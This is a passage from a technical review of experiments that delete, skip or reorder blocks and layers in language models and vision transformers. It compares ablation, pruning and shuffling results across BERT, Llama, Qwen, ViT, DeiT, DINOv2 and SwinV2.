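This evidence is weaker because the standard evaluation fine-tunes BERT, which lets it adapt to the new arrangement. In a separate test on Llama2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ARC slowed the decline in scores when they skipped fewer than 30% of the blocks, but made scores worse when they skipped more. The standard BERT curves could therefore understate the effect of mild disturbances.

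Looped parallel execution sometimes beat the intact model, both in the separate tests on a frozen BERT and with fine-tuning. Some GLUE tasks have only a few hundred test examples or fewer, so small gains may be noise. The frozen test is also still more lenient than the usual test on a vision transformer, which freezes the readout too, because the output layer added to BERT could learn to use the disturbed vectors.

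The BERT and Llama2 graphs also use different scales. Sun and colleagues averaged the raw scores for BERT, but for Llama2 they set random guessing to 0. Several GLUE tasks have two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50% on them and the BERT curve has less room to fall. The BERT tests, like the Llama2 tests, did not examine the outermost blocks.

### Holding the first four blocks fixed

In *SkipPipe*, Blagoev, Chen and Ersoy (2025) wanted to train language models across many machines while letting each batch of data skip part of the network, so they tested the effects of skipping and reordering blocks. They ran LLaMA-7B on Wikipedia text with the network intact, with a random 25% of the blocks skipped, with 50% skipped, and with two groups of four blocks swapped. They then repeated all four runs with the first four blocks fixed in place.

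The comparison separates the effect of how many blocks are missing from the effect of where they are. If an experimenter skips 8 of 32 blocks at random, there is a 70% chance of skipping at least one of the first four. With 16 skipped blocks, the chance is 95%. A test that doesn't protect the first blocks therefore usually disturbs the start of the network as well as its middle.

Blagoev and colleagues say the LLaMA-7B runs confirm what they saw while training a 12-block model divided into six groups of two. In that model, skipping the first group slowed learning more than skipping others. Swapping two neighbouring groups had a negligible effect, but swapping several groups, or groups further apart, did more harm. Because the small model was trained with these changes, it provides only indirect evidence about frozen models.

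A language model that tolerates the loss of any one middle block can still fail when it loses a quarter of its blocks, even if the first ones are kept. Blagoev and colleagues also trained a 24-block model with 500 million parameters in the ordinary way, then dropped random groups of blocks, though never the first group. Its perplexity on scientific papers rose from 8.59 when intact to 29.58 with 25% of the groups missing and 81 with half missing. The typical probability it gave to the correct token therefore fell from about 12% to 3% and then to 1%. Models that had skipped groups during training lost far less.

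### Tests on newer models

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped single blocks in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80. Besides the prediction, they measured how much each later block changed its update. If uₗ is the usual update of block l and ūₗ its update after an earlier block is missing, the relative change is

‖uₗ − ūₗ‖ / ‖uₗ‖

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. They took the largest value over all positions and prompts, mostly from ten GSM8K problems.

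Skipping a block in the first half of the network strongly changed what later blocks computed, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less. Swapping neighbouring blocks does harm only through such changes, so reordering should do less harm in the second half. Csordás and colleagues did not test swaps, but the prediction agrees with the near-orthogonal outputs that Lad and colleagues found beyond the midpoint of two smaller models.

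Nearly all blocks, including the late ones, mattered for predicting the current token. Csordás and colleagues then skipped a block only at earlier positions and measured the effect on predictions at later ones. Skipping a block in the second half had very little effect, apart from a few at the very top. Late blocks thus seem to refine the current prediction without producing much that later tokens use.

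The finding that nearly all blocks matter for the current token is compatible with middle blocks that tolerate changes. Csordás and colleagues chose mathematics because it is especially sensitive to disturbance, and they used a maximum, which picks out the worst case. A block that hardly matters for 99 tokens but is essential for one will look important by the maximum and dispensable by the average. The profile therefore depends heavily on how one pools the predictions.

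In the same paper, Csordás and colleagues found no increase in the use of later blocks on harder problems, either across the difficulty levels of a mathematics benchmark or as questions required more linked facts. This casts some doubt on the idea that reasoning suffers because the model works through successive steps at successive depths, since harder problems should then make more use of later blocks. Mathematics may still be sensitive to block order for other reasons, such as the precision that arithmetic needs.

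*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) later applied these measurements to Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in three versions: base models, models tuned to follow instructions, and models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It concludes that language models still need better ways to use their full depth.

Evidence for a fragile last block is weaker than for a fragile first one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* described a model in which only the first block was crucial. *ADEPT* (2025) later reported that bypassing early blocks harmed general knowledge the most, and that the importance of blocks then declined gradually towards the end, without levelling off in the middle or rising at the last block.

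*What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) lists the six to ten most important blocks in each of five models, judged by ablation, which means disabling a component and measuring the loss. Counting from 1, they are:

| Model | Blocks | Most important blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 1, 8, 12–14, 25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 1, 7, 9, 18, 30, 31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 1, 2, 7, 46–49, 64 |
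| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1, 2, 3, 8, 15, 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 1, 14–20, 36, 74 |

The first block appears in all five lists and the last in only two. Random lists of these lengths would include any given block 13–19% of the time, so appearing in two of five is weak evidence that the end is fragile. The table contains many middle blocks, but the middle could still be tolerant, because a list of fixed length has to include other blocks after the first, even if the damage there is slight.

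*No Free Swap* (2026) gives more support to the older results on swaps. Swapping blocks did comparatively little damage in Qwen3-8B as well as in Llama and Mistral models. Replacing one block with another damaged Qwen3-8B far more than swapping did.

The clearest exception is SmolLM2-135M, a small model with 30 blocks. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports how much perplexity rose after ablating each block. Block 12 had the largest effect, raising perplexity by 63,419%, to about 635 times its normal value. Block 11 had the next largest, multiplying perplexity by about 100, while block 2 multiplied it by 28 and block 29, the second to last, by only about 3. Ablating block 4 raised perplexity by just 13%, and ablating at least one other block did no harm.

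Perplexity exaggerates such contrasts, but the peak is still in the middle on a logarithmic scale. Small size alone does not explain it, since Lad and colleagues found the usual tolerant middle blocks in GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 blocks and 124 million parameters. An average over several models, or a profile with only a few measured positions, could easily miss a single indispensable block like this one.

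## Removing blocks, attention layers and MLP layers from vision transformers

Bhojanapalli and colleagues deleted blocks from twelve vision transformers and reported no indispensable middle block like the one in SmolLM2. The models cover every combination of two sizes (ViT-Base with 12 blocks and ViT-Large with 24), two patch sizes (16 and 32 pixels) and three pre-training datasets (standard ImageNet with about 1.3 million images, ImageNet-21k with about 12.8 million and JFT-300M with 300 million). All twelve finished training on standard ImageNet, so they share the same 1,000 classes.

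### Deleting one block at a time

Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that deleting the first block greatly reduced accuracy, but deleting any other block, or only its attention or MLP layer, did little damage. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, and models trained only on standard ImageNet lost less than those pre-trained on more images.

These models therefore share only part of the pattern usually reported for language models. They are sensitive to losing the first block and tolerate losing a middle one, but losing the last block does not have an unusually large effect. This evidence is fairly imprecise. Bhojanapalli and colleagues plot accuracy on an axis from 45% to 90% and set no threshold for a substantial loss, so a drop of several points could still count as tolerance.

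### Deleting several blocks

They then deleted random sets of up to 10 blocks from ViT-Base and up to 22 from ViT-Large, always keeping the first block. They drew 25 sets for each number of deletions, which is a good sample of the 55 ways to remove two of ViT-Base's other 11 blocks, but a tiny sample of the 1.1 million ways to remove 10 from ViT-Large.

Average accuracy declined gradually as more blocks were removed. It declined faster in the smaller models, at least partly because each of their blocks is a larger share of the network.

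Models pre-trained on more images tolerated fewer deletions. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that these models make fuller use of their blocks, and the accuracies of the intact models support this. With 16-pixel patches and training only on standard ImageNet, ViT-Large reaches 76.5% and ViT-Base 77.9%, so ViT-Large's twelve additional blocks don't improve accuracy. After pre-training on JFT-300M, ViT-Large reaches 87.1% and ViT-Base 84.1%. If extra blocks don't improve a model's accuracy, removing several of them presumably does little harm. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that blocks in ResNets became redundant when the network was large relative to its training data.

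### Scoring blocks by similarity

Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, extended these tests to five newer or differently trained models.

| Model | Blocks | Training | Intact ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 12 | ImageNet-21k, then standard ImageNet | 80.3% |
| DeiT-Base | 12 | Standard ImageNet only, with strong augmentation and regularisation | 81.8% |
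| DINOv2-Giant | 40 | 142 million images without labels, plus a readout trained on ImageNet | 86.5% |
| DINOv3 ViT-Large | 24 | Imitation of a teacher with about 7 billion parameters | No ImageNet readout |
| SwinV2-Base | 24 | Standard ImageNet | 84.7% |

Instead of deleting blocks at random, they ranked them by how little each one changes its input. For one token, the cosine similarity between the vectors entering and leaving block l is

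cos(yₗ₋₁, yₗ) = (yₗ₋₁ · yₗ) / (‖yₗ₋₁‖ ‖yₗ‖)

Viespoli and Nanni averaged this over all tokens of 512 images and defined the importance of a block as 1 minus the average. They deleted the least important blocks first.

Suppose a block receives the vector (3, 4) and returns (4, 3). Both have length 5, so the similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 and the importance is 0.04. If the block returns (6, 8) instead, the similarity is 1 and the importance is 0, even though the block has doubled the vector, because the score measures only changes in direction. It also doesn't measure whether later blocks or the readout use what changed.

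Averaging over tokens can also hide an important change. In this study, ViT-Base splits each 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patch tokens and adds one class token. If a block turned the class token by 90 degrees and left every patch token unchanged, the average similarity between its input and output would still be 196/197, or 0.995. The block would score as nearly useless, although the readout of ViT-Base uses only the class token.

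Despite these weaknesses, the score is consistent with the 2021 deletion results for the first block. That block has the lowest similarity in four of the five models and the second lowest in DINOv3.

### Removing blocks with the original readout

In the strictest test, the whole model stays frozen, including the readout. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after deleting similar shares of blocks, with the number deleted in brackets.

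| Share deleted | ViT-Base | DeiT-Base | DINOv2-Giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 81.8% | 86.5% |
| 8–10% | 73.2% (1) | 81.4% (1) | 86.5% (4) |
| 17–20% | 59.6% (2) | 79.2% (2) | 85.7% (8) |
| 30–33% | 3.3% (4) | 72.2% (4) | 81.1% (12) |
| 40–42% | – | 67.8% (5) | 65.1% (16) |

Removing 20% of DINOv2-Giant's blocks lowers its accuracy by 0.86 percentage points, a relative loss of just under 1%, and lets it process images 1.24 times as fast. Viespoli and Nanni link DINOv2-Giant's and SwinV2's tolerance of block removal to their greater depth. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because DeiT-Base keeps 83% of its original accuracy after losing five of its 12 blocks, while DINOv2-Giant keeps only 75% after losing a similar share, 16 of 40.

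Comparing ViT-Base with DeiT-Base is more informative because they have the same architecture. After four deletions, ViT-Base's accuracy has nearly collapsed, while DeiT-Base still classifies most images correctly. This fits the 2021 finding that models trained only on standard ImageNet tolerate more deletions, but the two models' training methods differ in more than the number of images.

The two models also lost different blocks. Counting from 1, the blocks to remove by the published scores are 7 to 10 in ViT-Base, a continuous gap in the middle, and 3, 4, 10 and 12 in DeiT-Base, which are more scattered. Another method, TOAST, replaces a run of consecutive blocks with a single linear map fitted to imitate them, so its results help separate the effect of training from that of position. When Viespoli and Nanni chose the four-block run that preserved accuracy best, DeiT-Base reached 58.8%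 and ViT-Base 21.8%. Consecutive gaps therefore hurt DeiT-Base more than scattered ones, even with the linear map, but it remains far more tolerant than ViT-Base.

Block 12, the last block of DeiT-Base, is the third to be removed in the ranking, and removing it lowers accuracy only from 79.2% to 77.5%. This is further evidence that a vision transformer can lose its last block without a large drop in accuracy.

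ViT-Base loses 7 points when one block is deleted, which seems hard to reconcile with the tolerance that Bhojanapalli and colleagues reported. However, the deleted block was a poor choice. Viespoli and Nanni usually ranked blocks using Tiny-ImageNet, whose 64-by-64-pixel images they enlarged to fit each model. When they recomputed the ranking on 500 ImageNet training images, deleting the top-ranked block led to a loss of only 4.3 points. The 2021 models also worked at a higher resolution, 384 by 384 pixels in most cases, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues may have considered a loss of 4 to 7 points insubstantial. On the damage scale, 7 points is about 0.09.

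In DINOv2-Giant, the first eight blocks deleted are 3 to 9 and either 10 or 39, which tie in the published scores. Most lie in the first quarter of the network. Viespoli and Nanni note that studies of language models have usually found that the deeper blocks change their input least. But all the scores in DINOv2-Giant lie between 0.939 and 0.984, so small differences decide the order. Ranking the blocks with ImageNet images instead raised accuracy after 12 deletions from 81.1% to 84.7%, but in DeiT-Base the same change lowered accuracy after five deletions from 67.8% to 54.4%.

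### Retraining the readout

In their second set of experiments, Viespoli and Nanni kept the remaining blocks frozen but trained a new linear readout for five epochs (passes through the training images) on each of 12 datasets, including plankton, tree bark, satellite and medical images. This test is more lenient because the new readout can adapt to the disturbance, as in the frozen BERT tests.

With four of its blocks removed, ViT-Base had an ImageNet accuracy of 3.3% using the original readout. With new readouts, its average accuracy on the 12 datasets fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The shortened network apparently still separated the classes in these datasets, although the original readout no longer worked on its output. The new readouts may not explain the whole difference, because a dataset with four or ten classes requires less detail than ImageNet, which has 1,000.

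For DINOv2-Giant, the typical change after eight deletions was close to zero, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to +0.6 points. Viespoli and Nanni count this as equivalent because the interval lies within the 2-point margin they had set in advance. At 12 deletions the interval runs from −3.6 to +1.4 points, so there may be no loss, or a loss larger than the margin.

DINOv3 was much less tolerant of losing blocks. Its average accuracy fell from 84.9% to 77.2% after four deletions and to 57.1% after eight, a third of its blocks. Viespoli and Nanni conjecture that imitating a far larger teacher leaves a model with little spare capacity. They tested only one model trained this way, so it is hard to rule out DINOv3's other differences as the cause. The result counts against a simple rule that deeper models tolerate more deletions, because DINOv3 has twice as many blocks as ViT-Base and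 did worse after losing the same share.

Some shortened models beat their intact versions, partly because five epochs were sometimes too few to train the readout properly. On ColorBG, a set of 300 tissue images, the readout of the intact DINOv2-Giant predicted the same class for every image and scored 41.7%. Without eight MLP layers, the model scored 85%. That gain reflects a failed baseline and is poor evidence that the removed layers were harmful. Repeated measurements of the same intact model can also differ. DINOv2-Giant has a validation accuracy of 73.8% on the satellite dataset LCZ42 in one comparison and 78.0% in the others.

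### Guided and random removal

Viespoli and Nanni tested whether it matters which blocks or layers are removed. On five datasets, they compared removal by similarity ranking with removing the same number at random, using three random draws per setting and retraining the readout each time. The similarity ranking did better in 37 of 46 comparisons, by 5.3 points on average.

Nearly all of the clear evidence comes from ViT-Base and SwinV2, where choosing blocks by the ranking worked better than choosing them at random in 23 of 24 comparisons. ViT-Base lost 4.2 points when four blocks were deleted using the ranking and 13.3 points when the four were chosen at random. The random sets could include the first block, and a random choice of four blocks from 12 would include it a third of the time, so some of the ranking's advantage may come from avoiding that block.

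In DINOv2-Giant, the average advantage was 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Almost all of it came from Pest, a dataset of only 562 images, and without Pest the average over the remaining 18 comparisons was 0.2 points. Viespoli and Nanni conclude that redundancy in this model is spread throughout its depth, so how many parts are removed matters more than which ones.

Judging by the random draws, even the first block may be less critical in this setting. Removing 16 of 40 blocks at random removes the first block 40% of the time, so three independent draws have a 78% chance of removing it at least once. Yet the three results differed by only about a point on the two datasets tested, and the average loss was 0.8 points. At least one of these networks probably ran without its first block and still classified well after its readout was retrained.

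Position matters much more with the original readout than with a retrained one. TOAST replaced 12 consecutive blocks of DINOv2-Giant with a linear map. Accuracy was 84.0% when the blocks were chosen by accuracy on a separate set of images, but only 62.7% when they were the blocks the map imitated most closely. The number of blocks was the same, so the 21-point gap comes from where they were and how well the map worked there. The claim that almost any blocks can be removed therefore applies to moderate removal with a retrained readout, and should not be extended to a fully frozen model.

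### Attention layers and MLP layers

Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that removing attention layers hurt vision transformers more than removing the same number of MLP layers. They believed the opposite was true of language models, citing their own unpublished experiments and hints in an earlier paper. More direct evidence comes from LLM-Drop, the pruning method for language models that Viespoli and Nanni adapted. According to Viespoli and Nanni, its creators found that attention layers were consistently the most redundant and that removing MLP layers caused severe damage.

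Viespoli and Nanni report that whether attention or MLP layers are more redundant in vision transformers depends on the model. When they ranked both kinds together by redundancy, attention layers came first in DINOv2-Giant and SwinV2, while MLP layers came first in ViT-Base and DeiT-Base. In DeiT-Base, 11 of the 12 MLP layers ranked ahead of every attention layer.

The ranking measures similarity, whereas Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured accuracy, so it only appears to contradict their 2021 result. The accuracies that Viespoli and Nanni report, averaged over the 12 datasets with retrained readouts, agree with the earlier study.

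| Model | Intact | 4 attention layers removed | 4 MLP layers removed | 8 attention layers removed | 8 MLP layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 79.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% | 60.4% | 76.1% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 82.0% | 82.4% | 86.8% | 83.7% | 87.5% |
| DINOv3 | 84.9% | 67.6% | 80.8% | 41.4% | 55.8% |
| SwinV2 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 81.2% | 80.7% | 84.3% |

In every pair, accuracy is higher after removing MLP layers. This also holds for all the larger numbers of removals that Viespoli and Nanni list, 17 pairs in total. The gap in DINOv2-Giant is partly due to ColorBG, where the baseline readout failed and removing MLP layers happened to fix it. No such failure explains the large gaps in ViT-Base and DINOv3.

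The ranking often chose attention and MLP layers from different blocks, which could bias a comparison between the two kinds. The positions match in a few cases. In DINOv3, the four highest-scoring attention layers and the four highest-scoring MLP layers are all in the last four blocks. Removing these attention layers lowered accuracy by about 16 points on a typical dataset, while removing the MLP layers lowered it by about 3. The ten attention layers and ten MLP layers removed from DINOv2-Giant all come from its last ten blocks. With the original readout, the model kept 83.7% of its accuracy without the attention layers and 89.5% without the MLP layers.

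Removing every layer of one kind also avoids the problem that results depend on which positions are chosen. DINOv2-Giant averages 55.0% without any attention layers and 68.5% without any MLP layers. ViT-Base averages 15.1% without attention layers and 57.3% without MLP layers. The 15.1% was almost inevitable, because without attention nothing from the image reaches the class token. It is close to the 14.3% that ViT-Base averages with all 12 blocks removed.

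Removing an MLP layer from ViT-Base does less harm than removing an attention layer, even though the MLP layer has about 4.7 million weights, twice as many as the attention layer.

The results are least clear for SwinV2. With the original readout, it kept 96.2% of its accuracy after eight attention layers were removed, and the first MLP removals reduced accuracy about as little. Removing MLP layers reduces its accuracy less than removing attention layers only after the readout is retrained. The similarity ranking, which puts its attention layers first for removal, may therefore be a reasonable guide when the readout stays frozen.

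So the measure explains most of the disagreement between the two vision studies, but the difference from language models remains. One possible reason is that the class token gets all its information about the image through attention, whereas the last token of a text already represents a word that helps to predict the next one. Neither study tests this. Both studies also compare their vision results with language experiments that used different models, tasks and measures, so the size of the difference is unknown.

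### Whole blocks and single layers

Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that removing single layers did less harm than removing the same number of blocks, and they infer that the attention and MLP layers of a block are only weakly adapted to each other. Removing one layer should do less harm than removing its whole block, unless the two layers depend closely on each other. If the MLP layer worked properly only on the output of its own attention layer, removing only the attention layer could be worse than removing both.

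Viespoli and Nanni found that DINOv2-Giant, with its original readout, kept 98.4% of its accuracy when they removed ten whole blocks, more than when they removed only ten attention layers or only ten MLP layers. They call this counterintuitive, since removing ten blocks discards twice as many layers.

The positions of the deleted layers may explain the difference. The ten deleted blocks are 3 to 11 and 39, while the ten deleted attention layers and the ten deleted MLP layers come from blocks 31 to 40. The experiment therefore compares removing whole blocks, mostly near the start, with removing single layers near the end. It does not show that removing a whole block does less harm than removing one of its own layers. Testing that would require removing only the attention layers, or only the MLP layers, from blocks 3 to 11 and 39.

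The frozen readout probably adds to the effect, because no later blocks can compensate for a change near the end. With retrained readouts, the reversal disappears. DINOv2-Giant averages 51.9% with 28 whole blocks removed, 78.2% with 28 attention layers removed and 84.7% with 28 MLP layers removed.

The scores used to rank the single layers are also doubtful. In the last block of DINOv3, the published similarity between input and output is 0.997 for the attention layer and 0.999 for the MLP layer. These correspond to turns of about 4.4 and 2.6 degrees, so the whole block should turn its input by at most 7 degrees and have a similarity of at least 0.99, but the published value is 0.135. In some early blocks of DINOv2-Giant, the layers appear to turn their input far more than the whole block does, even if one turn partly cancels the other. The block scores and layer scores must therefore be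 calculated from different quantities. This doesn't affect the accuracies, but the ranking may have passed over early layers that could have been removed with less loss of accuracy.

### Removal followed by retraining

Studies that retrain the blocks after removing layers measure how well a network can recover, not how well a frozen model tolerates the removal. In *MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner*, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2024) removed five of DeiT-Base's 12 attention layers without losing accuracy, but they faded the layers out over 300 epochs of training. The choice of layers still mattered, since removing six lowered accuracy by 0.3 points with their selection method and by about 7 points with a random selection.

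Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Depth Pruning for Vision Transformers*, also measured accuracy before any retraining. In DeiT-Small, a narrower version of DeiT-Base, removing one attention layer lowered accuracy by less than 5% at most positions. In MLP layers, they removed only the nonlinear function between the two sets of weights, and at most positions accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance. After ten epochs of retraining, the two kinds of removal led to similar accuracy.

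The collapse when only the nonlinear function is removed suggests that a wrong update can do far more damage than a missing one. Without that function, the MLP layer still adds an update, but one unlike any that later blocks received in training. Deleting the whole layer removes the update, so the collapse does not prove that MLP layers are indispensable.

### SwinV2 and changes of resolution

Unlike the models with a constant resolution, SwinV2 has stage boundaries similar to those where Veit and colleagues found small peaks of damage in ResNets. Its 24 blocks, which compute attention within small windows of the image, form four stages of 2, 2, 18 and 2 blocks. Between stages, a patch-merging layer halves the resolution and doubles the length of the vectors. Viespoli and Nanni never removed these merging layers, much as Veit and colleagues kept the projections in their ResNets.

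If changes of resolution created fragile points, the first blocks after them (3, 5 and 23) should change their inputs more than neighbouring blocks do.

| First block of a stage | Similarity of the block before | Its own similarity | Similarity of the block after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.711 | 0.637 | 0.810 |
| 5 | 0.810 | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| 23 | 0.957 | 0.969 | 0.962 |

Only block 3 fits this expectation. Similarity otherwise rises fairly steadily from 0.235 at block 1 to 0.986 at blocks 17 and 18, then dips slightly. This pattern is better evidence that the early blocks are especially important than that each change of resolution has a special role. Similarity is an indirect measure of importance, though, because a block can matter a great deal without changing the direction of its input much.

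The deletions provide some evidence about the last change of resolution. The scores rank blocks 13 to 24 as the first 12 to delete, which is the entire second half of the network, including both blocks of the last stage. With these blocks deleted and the readouts retrained, average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 80.0% for the intact model. On a typical dataset, the change could be anything from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 3.7. The network can therefore work without the blocks after the last change of resolution, at least when the readout can adapt. With the original readout, SwinV2's accuracy began to decline after only a few block deletions.

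SwinV2 lost 10.6 points when eight blocks were deleted at random and 4.9 when the deletions were guided. A random set of eight has about a 72% chance of including at least one of blocks 3, 5 and 23, which each begin a new stage, and an 83% chance of including at least one of the first four blocks. Either fragile stage boundaries or a fragile start would explain the larger loss. Deleting blocks 3, 5 and 23 one at a time, with each of their neighbours as a control, would distinguish these explanations.

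## Changing the order of blocks in vision transformers

Removing any single block after the first usually reduces a vision transformer's accuracy only slightly, but Freiberger and colleagues found that vision transformers fail completely when all their blocks run in random order. These results are compatible because a full shuffle changes the input of nearly every block at once. Swapping two neighbouring blocks is a much milder change, and may even do less harm than deleting one of them, because both blocks' updates still reach the output.

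### A swap and a deletion in two linear blocks

Consider a network with two blocks and vectors of two components. Block 1 adds e times the second component to the first, and block 2 adds e times the first component to the second. As matrices, their updates are

F₁ = [[0, e], [0, 0]] and F₂ = [[0, 0], [e, 0]]

For x = (1, 1) and e = 0.1, block 1 turns x into (1.1, 1). Block 2 then adds 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11 to the second component, so the output is (1.1, 1.11). The table compares this with the other two cases and repeats the calculation for e = 1.

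| | e = 0.1 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal output | (1.1, 1.11) | (2, 3) |
| Output after the swap | (1.11, 1.1) | (3, 2) |
| Output without block 1 | (1, 1.1) | (1, 2) |
| Distance of the swapped output from normal | 0.014 | 1.41 |
| Distance of the output without block 1 from normal | 0.10 | 1.41 |

With small updates, the swap moves the output about a seventh as far as the deletion. At e = 1 the two distances are equal, and above that the swap does more. Multiplying out the blocks shows why. If I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged, the two orders give

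(I + F₂)(I + F₁)x = (I + F₁ + F₂ + F₂F₁)x

(I + F₁)(I + F₂)x = (I + F₁ + F₂ + F₁F₂)x

All terms except the products cancel, so the difference is (F₂F₁ − F₁F₂)x = (−e², e²). Deleting block 1 removes (F₁ + F₂F₁)x = (e, e²). Halving e therefore cuts the effect of the swap to a quarter, but the effect of the deletion only to about half.

Without residual connections, the normal output would be F₂F₁x = (0, e²) and the swapped output F₁F₂x = (e², 0), which are orthogonal however small e is. *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (Zhao, Pascual and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar contrast between small convolutional networks with and without residual connections, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Swapping neighbouring layers reduced accuracy to chance in the plain network, even with layer normalisation, but hardly lowered it when every layer had a residual connection. The gradual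 decline that Veit and colleagues saw in ResNets is also consistent with this effect of residual connections.

Swapping two blocks can be harmless even when their updates are large, as long as neither block uses what the other changes. For example, if the input is (1, 1) and one block doubles the first component while the other doubles the second, the output is (2, 2) in either order, although deleting the first block gives (1, 2).

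A small change in the output can still change the prediction. If a readout picks the larger component, the swap in the table changes the prediction at both values of e, while the deletion never does. At e = 0.1 the two components differ by only 0.01, so a tiny change is enough. A swap could therefore reduce accuracy more than a deletion on images where the network's top two scores are nearly equal, even though it changes the vectors less.

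### What the linear example leaves out

In the example, e sets both the size of an update and how strongly the update responds to a change in the block's input. In a real, nonlinear block, the size and the strength of the response can differ. Suppose two neighbouring blocks would each produce an update of length u from the same input, and that a change in either block's input changes its update by at most r times the size of that change. Swapping the blocks then changes their combined output by at most 2ru, while deleting one of them changes it by at least (1 − r)u. Swapping is therefore certain to change the output less than deleting when r is below one third, whatever the size of u.

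*No Free Swap* estimates this sensitivity in two language models with 24 blocks each. In GPT-2-Medium, the average value is 17.7 at the first block, falls to 0.75 at block 21 and rises to 2.2 at the last block. In Pythia-410M, it is 15.0 at the first block, close to 1 at block 13 and 12.3 at the last block. None of these values is below one third, so the simple bound doesn't explain why Lad and colleagues found that swapping blocks in the middle of language models has a milder effect than deleting them.

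These estimates are for the worst possible change of input, though, and a neighbour's update may not point in that direction. The two effects of a swap can also cancel. In Dherin and Munn's expansion, swapping two blocks changes the output by f₂′f₁ − f₁′f₂, up to sign and to second order. If the two blocks compute nearly the same function, these terms are nearly equal. The terms might also be equal when the blocks are quite different, and *No Free Swap* suggests this may be why some models tolerate swaps much better than replacements.

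The example also covers only two blocks. In a vision transformer, later blocks can enlarge or reduce the error, and attention can spread an error in one token to all the others. The algebra makes it plausible that vision transformers tolerate swapping adjacent blocks, but only a test on trained models can show whether they do.

### Running all twelve blocks in random order

Freiberger and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 (a ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches) and a version of DeiT-Base that was also trained to imitate a convolutional network. As a baseline, they trained each model for one more epoch on ImageNet with its blocks in the normal order, repeated this five times, and averaged the results.

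With their blocks in the normal order, ViT-B/16 classified 82.61% of the validation images correctly and DeiT-Base 81.16%. With the blocks in random order, accuracy fell to 0.13% and 0.12%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The accuracy of versions adapted to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, fell from 89.62% and 87.31% to 0.64% and 0.53%, below the 1% expected from guessing.

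Moving the first block can't be the only cause of the collapse, provided that the 0.13% average covers many orders. One order in 12 keeps the first block in place. Even if ViT-B/16 scored zero with every other order, its average with these could be no more than 12 × 0.13%, or about 1.6%.

It is unclear whether Freiberger and colleagues drew a new order for every pass through the network. They say they did in their deletion tests, but they explain one odd result there by referring to five random permutations. If they used only five orders, that would be a very small sample of the 479 million possible ones. There would be a 65% chance that the first block moved in all five, and the limit of 1.6% would no longer hold.

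### Why the collapse is not a fair comparison with language models

The tests on language models disturbed much less of the network. Lad and colleagues swapped only neighbouring blocks, and Sun and colleagues kept the outer blocks in place when they shuffled the others. The table shows how much the choice of test matters in a 12-block network, which has 66 pairs of blocks. The figures for shuffles are averages over all possible orders.

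| Test | Pairs in reverse order | Kendall's tau | Places moved by each affected block | Chance that the first block moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adjacent swap, chosen at random | 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1 in 11 |
| Shuffle of the middle six | 7.5 | 0.77 | 1.9 | None |
| Shuffle of the middle ten | 22.5 | 0.32 | 3.3 | None |
| Full shuffle | 33 | 0 | 4.0 | 11 in 12 |

Shuffling the middle six blocks is the closest match to shuffling the middle 17 of Llama2-7B's 32 blocks, which gives an average tau of 0.73. A full shuffle reverses more than four times as many pairs of blocks as a shuffle of the middle six. It also moves the first block, the only one vision transformers cannot easily lose, in 11 cases out of 12.

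BERT-Base is a closer comparison because it also has 12 blocks and a class token, and Zhao and colleagues shuffled it much more thoroughly. They trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it reached 80.14% accuracy. They then reordered its blocks without further training. Swapping neighbouring blocks lowered accuracy by only 2% on average. They also kept randomly chosen blocks in place and shuffled the rest, testing 100 orders for each number of fixed blocks. When three or fewer blocks stayed fixed, the median accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance for three classes.

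A language transformer can therefore tolerate adjacent swaps and still fail under a near-complete shuffle. ViT-B/16 could also tolerate adjacent swaps despite its collapse, so the collapse is not evidence that vision transformers tolerate reordering less than language models do.

BERT-Base may still have collapsed less completely than ViT-B/16. Zhao and colleagues report that many orders scored well above chance at every number of fixed blocks, whereas very few orders of ViT-B/16 can have done so if the sample was large, because the average was only 0.13%. The tasks are too different to settle the comparison, since a three-way choice needs less detail than a choice among 1,000 classes. A frozen readout can also fail when the vectors still contain useful information, as Viespoli and Nanni found with a shortened ViT-Base.

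The BERT results also cast some doubt on the idea that moving the first block causes the failure under shuffling. Zhao and colleagues swapped every possible pair of blocks in BERT-Base, and accuracy was still 62% after swapping blocks 1 and 11 and 70% after swapping blocks 1 and 12. They suggest that the first and last blocks are similar because both are close to the model's input or output. Since BERT-Base did not fail with its first block at the far end, the failure under shuffling may depend more on how many blocks are moved, though this may not hold for vision transformers.

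### The missing tests on frozen vision transformers

No published test appears to swap neighbouring blocks, or shuffle only the middle ones, in a frozen vision transformer. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "swapping" for a test on DINOv2, but it describes replacing one block with another rather than exchanging the two.

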